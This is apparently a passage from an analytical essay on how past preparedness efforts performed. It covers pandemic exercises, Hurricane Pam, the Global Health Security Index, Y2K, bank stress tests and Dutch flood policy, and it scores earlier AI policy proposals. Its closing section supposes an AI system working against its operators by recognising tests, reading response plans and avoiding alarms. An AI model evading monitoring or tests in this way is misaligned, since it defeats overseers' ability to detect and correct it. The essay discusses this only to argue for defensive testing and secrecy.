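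The evidence for these failures is unusually strong, because the Inquiry could compel officials to hand over documents and testify under oath. There is weaker evidence on what better preparation would have achieved. South Korea and Taiwan had expanded their testing systems after earlier outbreaks and contained the first spread of Covid-19, which suggests that the unfinished actions from Alice were worth finishing. But both governments and their citizens had recent experience of a dangerous coronavirus, so testing probably explains only part of the difference. Naming an owner for each action would have exposed the neglect in Britain, but it wouldn't have solved the shortage of staff and money that a senior official reported in August 2017.

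### American exercises and planning scenarios

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion pandemic exercise between January and August 2019. In its scenario, travellers spread a new influenza virus from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020). The final four-day exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals.

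HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to direct other departments. HHS would have needed more than $10 billion immediately. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports. HHS and the emergency agency FEMA used different information systems, and both sent briefings to the White House, so participants didn't know which was official.

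Several of these problems returned in 2020. HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. But the last exercise ended only about five months before the first American case of Covid-19, and HHS dated its report January 2020. That was too little time to build a mask industry, though officials could have settled who briefs the White House. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so its inaction is harder to excuse.

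The Hurricane Pam exercise also came too late for officials to finish planning, and they did not use all the time they had. In July 2004, more than 250 officials spent five days planning for a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans and killed over 60,000 people. They drafted plans for search and rescue, shelter and medical care. Planning for transport was unfinished when Katrina flooded the city in August 2005, partly because FEMA had not paid for follow-up workshops. Some participants later credited the exercise with improving rescue work and the evacuation by car. The worst gap was in transport for people without cars, the least complete part of the plan.

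At the same time, the Department of Homeland Security was using 15 planning scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that twelve of these concerned terrorism. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. Katrina struck while the department was still drafting its Target Capabilities List, so the list probably explains little about that failure.

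A list built around terrorism can still help in other disasters, since evacuation and emergency shelter are useful after a hurricane as well as after a bombing. But federal auditors repeatedly found that FEMA had no good way to measure whether the country was getting better prepared, and the department replaced the list in 2011. Nobody knows how much the choice of scenarios changed officials' performance.

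### Did better-prepared countries have fewer Covid deaths?

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their international commitments, and wider political and social risks. The first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first.

The Global Health Security index did poorly in early comparisons with COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of deaths up to mid-2020, found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its deaths per million, meaning that higher-scoring countries had reported somewhat more deaths.

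A country with good laboratories identifies more of its Covid deaths, though, and rich countries tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and divided them by the number a country would have had with American death rates at each age:

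mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US Covid death rate at age i × population at age i)

For example, suppose that in the reference country Covid kills 0.1 percent of people under 65 and 1 percent of those over 65, and that two other countries have 10 million people each.

| | People over 65 | Expected deaths | Actual excess deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older country | 2 million | 28,000 | 21,000 | 0.75 |
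| Younger country | 0.5 million | 14,500 | 17,400 | 1.20 |

The older country has more deaths but did better once age is taken into account. In the real data, the correlation between index score and mortality was +0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after, so higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. Index scores accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in age-adjusted mortality between countries. After adjusting for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower.

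This result depends on one research institute's estimates of excess deaths. The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues instead used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Jennifer Nuzzo, who co-wrote the study, had also helped lead the work on the index.

Adjusted comparisons do not always favour the index. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used the same institute's estimates of infections and deaths for 177 countries, adjusted them for age, income and other factors, and found no meaningful link with preparedness scores. They did find a link with trust, and estimate that there might have been 40 percent fewer infections if every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust between people, assuming that trust itself causes the difference.

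The correlation between index scores and death rates also depends on the date and the countries compared. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that, among EU countries and Britain, it went from +0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher scores predicted lower excess mortality in countries with land borders but not on islands, which could close themselves off.

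The index may mostly measure how well a country works overall. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker when rich countries and emerging economies were analyzed separately. Smaller groups also make a real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparation was useless.

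The components show a similar pattern in Ledesma and colleagues' data. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with mortality, having an emergency plan −0.27, and having exercised one only −0.12, which is too weak to rule out chance. A national AI preparedness score that counted plans, institutes and exercises could easily miss the most important factor, which may be how effective the government is.

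### The year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily to find and correct these dates. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the world total at about $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts it at almost £400 billion, roughly twice as much at the exchange rate of the time. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

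The economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K preparations was wasted or misdirected. His main evidence in *Y2K* is that schools, small businesses and whole countries that had done little to prepare also had few problems. The lack of serious incidents in 1999 was an early sign that the danger had been overestimated, because the consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30 percent of failures would come before 2000, as programs began to calculate future dates. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems beforehand and the rest only when they failed.

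Defenders of the repairs reply that Russia and many poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Countries that spent little may also have used software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. If so, they avoided failures partly because others had paid for repairs, and comparing countries understates what the repairs achieved. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* lists real failures, including satellites that were out of action for hours, and says people found them trivial only because they had expected an apocalypse.

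Both sides can be right about different systems. Repairing a system early makes sense when

cost of early repair < chance of failure × (cost of late repair + damage)

Suppose a school library's program would have cost $10,000 to correct before 2000 and had an even chance of failing. If a failure would have cost $6,000 in repairs and inconvenience, waiting would have cost $3,000 on average. For a power station that needed a $1 million early repair and had a 10 percent chance of a failure costing $100 million, waiting would have cost at least $10 million. Quiggin's criticism is convincing for systems like the library's, which were probably a large part of the total, but it is a poor guide to AI risks that nobody could reverse. Unlike AI, the year 2000 problem also had a known deadline and a well-understood cause.

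### When findings bring money and deadlines

In early 2009, US bank supervisors tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession. In May they published the results for each bank. They estimated that losses could reach about $600 billion over two years, and they required ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion between them by November. The Treasury promised to supply the capital if private investors would not. Nine of the ten raised enough, and the government put more money into the tenth, the car lender GMAC.

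The supervisors had chosen a realistic scenario. They assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009 and 10.3 percent in 2010, and the actual figures were 9.3 and 9.6 percent. Confidence in the banks recovered after the results came out, but the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and the end of the recession also helped, so it is uncertain how much the tests contributed. The extra capital is easier to attribute to the tests, because the supervisors ordered the banks to raise it and they did.

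Each shortfall found in the stress tests had someone responsible for it, an amount, a deadline and a source of money, unlike the actions from Exercise Alice. Tests without credible consequences were much less effective. European supervisors passed Ireland's main banks in July 2010, four months before Ireland needed an international rescue.

Dutch flood planners found a way to keep their work funded in years without floods. A 2012 law gave their Delta Programme a dedicated fund and a commissioner who reports on progress every year. The planners deal with deep uncertainty by reviewing their main strategies every six years and trying to keep later options open, for example by reserving land for wider dikes.

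In July 2021, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany and about 40 in Belgium, but nobody in the Netherlands. Dutch engineers had widened the river Meuse and raised its dikes after floods in the 1990s, and that work probably reduced the damage. But the German deaths were mostly in narrow, steep valleys, where water rises much faster, so the difference in deaths overstates how much the Dutch work helped. No sea flood like the one in 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, has yet tested the newer, adaptive part of the system.

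### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Advocates of preparedness often cite two American studies. "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared spending and disaster damage across US counties and estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. In 2019, the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that $1 of federal mitigation grants saves $6, and that $1 spent on meeting modern building codes saves $11.

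These are different measurements, and neither confirms the other. Healy and Malhotra's figure is a statistical estimate from past spending, and it could be wrong if counties that spent more also differed in other ways. The institute used engineering models of expected losses and put a money value on deaths and injuries. It estimated that about $27 billion of grants over 23 years produced $160 billion of benefits. That averages $6 per dollar spent, with a range from about $3 for earthquakes to $7 for river floods.

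The ratios may not apply to AI. Insurers and engineers have long records of floods and know how water damages a house, while nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI. FEMA also normally requires applicants to show that a project will save more than it costs, so the projects the institute studied had already passed a test that most AI proposals have not.

Strengthened buildings also last for decades. Suppose a project brings the same benefit every year for 75 years, future benefits lose 2.2 percent of their value each year, and the total return is $6 per dollar. If new technology made the project obsolete after five years, the return would be

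6 × 4.7 / 36.6 ≈ $0.77

where 4.7 and 36.6 are the present values of $1 a year for five and 75 years. A profitable project becomes a loss. An AI test that models outgrow in a year has to prevent far more harm per year than a stronger roof does. On the other hand, an AI catastrophe could be so much worse than any flood that even a small reduction in its probability would justify the cost, but that argument needs an estimate of the risk and gets no support from the disaster ratios.

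Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. This finding may transfer better to AI. If it does, politicians who prepare for an AI emergency should expect little reward from voters.

### The record of earlier AI proposals

AI preparedness now has its own short track record. In January 2022, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley published a list of biosecurity projects, several of which also defend against misuse of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, published "12 tentative ideas for US AI policy" in April 2023. Finnveden's list followed in January 2024, and its governance part is on Forethought's site. The table scores ten proposals from these lists by whether what they proposed exists in December 2026.

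| Proposal | List | Exists? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning centre for unknown pathogens | Snyder-Beattie and Alley, 2022 | Partly | Pilots sequence wastewater, but there is no worldwide system |
| Licences for developing frontier models | Muehlhauser, 2023 | No | A June 2026 executive order rules them out |
| Tracking of advanced chips | Muehlhauser, 2023 | No | Export controls, but no full register |
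| Mandatory incident reports | Muehlhauser, 2023 | Partly | In force in California, from January in New York; no general federal duty |
| Independent tests and audits | Muehlhauser, 2023 | Partly | Evaluators work inside two developers by invitation |
| Means of rapidly shutting down large computing clusters | Muehlhauser, 2023 | No | No dedicated American power is publicly known |
| Tests of whether AI speeds up AI research | Forethought, 2024 | Yes | METR and developers run them |
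| Rules for AI when its human authorities disagree | Forethought, 2024 | Partly | Some developers publish rules, but no outside body settles disputes |
| Norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion | Forethought, 2024 | No | No government has adopted one |
| Ways for rivals to verify a joint slowdown | Forethought, 2024 | No | Mostly research |

With half a point for each "partly", the score is 3 out of 10. That is respectable for lists two to five years old, but it depends on which items the table includes. The table leaves out pure research questions, which fill much of Finnveden's list. Including them would raise the score, since a question can count as answered once someone has written a paper on it. The score would fall if the table included his most ambitious ideas, such as a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, chosen from nations in proportion to population, to decide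 how to handle an intelligence explosion.

All five missing measures need a national government or an agreement between rivals. A company, a charity or a single American state could start the other five on its own. This is somewhat encouraging for founders, but it makes plans that depend on shutdown powers or verification look less promising.

The score also doesn't show whether the lists had any effect. The organisation that became METR was testing models for dangerous autonomy before Finnveden wrote his list, and Finnveden noted that such work could already begin. The European Union proposed reporting of serious AI incidents in 2021, two years before Muehlhauser recommended it for the United States. The lists seem to have recorded what a small field was already discussing at least as much as they prompted new work.

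Putting a measure in place also doesn't guarantee that it works. Several incident-reporting rules were in force in 2026, yet OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Measures can also disappear, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did. Some proposals could do harm even if they succeed. Forethought warns that a persuasive case for explosive growth might encourage people to race towards it.

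### Invisible successes, selected cases and adaptive opponents

A prevented disaster can't be observed, and when disasters are rare, years without one are only weak evidence that a preparedness programme works. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a working programme would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, if the programme works, and 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, if it doesn't. Someone who was initially 50 percent confident that the programme works should be only about 53 percent confident after ten such years. Planners therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a drill succeeded or a bank raised its capital.

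The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Crimson Contagion and Hurricane Pam because a similar disaster followed each one. If governments ran 50 exercises and each had a 5 percent chance of resembling a later disaster, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one did, even if the planners had no foresight. Inquiries have the opposite bias, because governments set them up after failures and rarely investigate an outbreak that officials stopped early. A fairer study would include every exercise a government ran in a given decade, whether or not a similar disaster followed, and count how many of the agreed actions the government completed within two years.

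Neither correction accounts for intelligent opponents, which can adapt to defences. Raising a levee doesn't change a hurricane's course, and the two-digit dates didn't change to avoid detection. An AI system that works against its operators might read a published response plan, recognise a test or avoid behaviour that sets off an alarm. Terrorism and computer crime are closer comparisons than floods, because attackers there also look for the weakest point. Skilled people need to test defences against such opponents regularly by trying to get round them, and the disaster figures don't show how quickly the defences would lose value without this testing.

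Secrecy would help against an adaptive AI, but it can also stop people from preparing. In Britain, local officials could not plan for quarantine because nobody had shown them the results of Exercise Alice. AI planners could tell everyone who has to act what to do and whom to call, and withhold only details that would help an AI system or a criminal avoid detection, such as the exact monitoring rules and the timing of checks.
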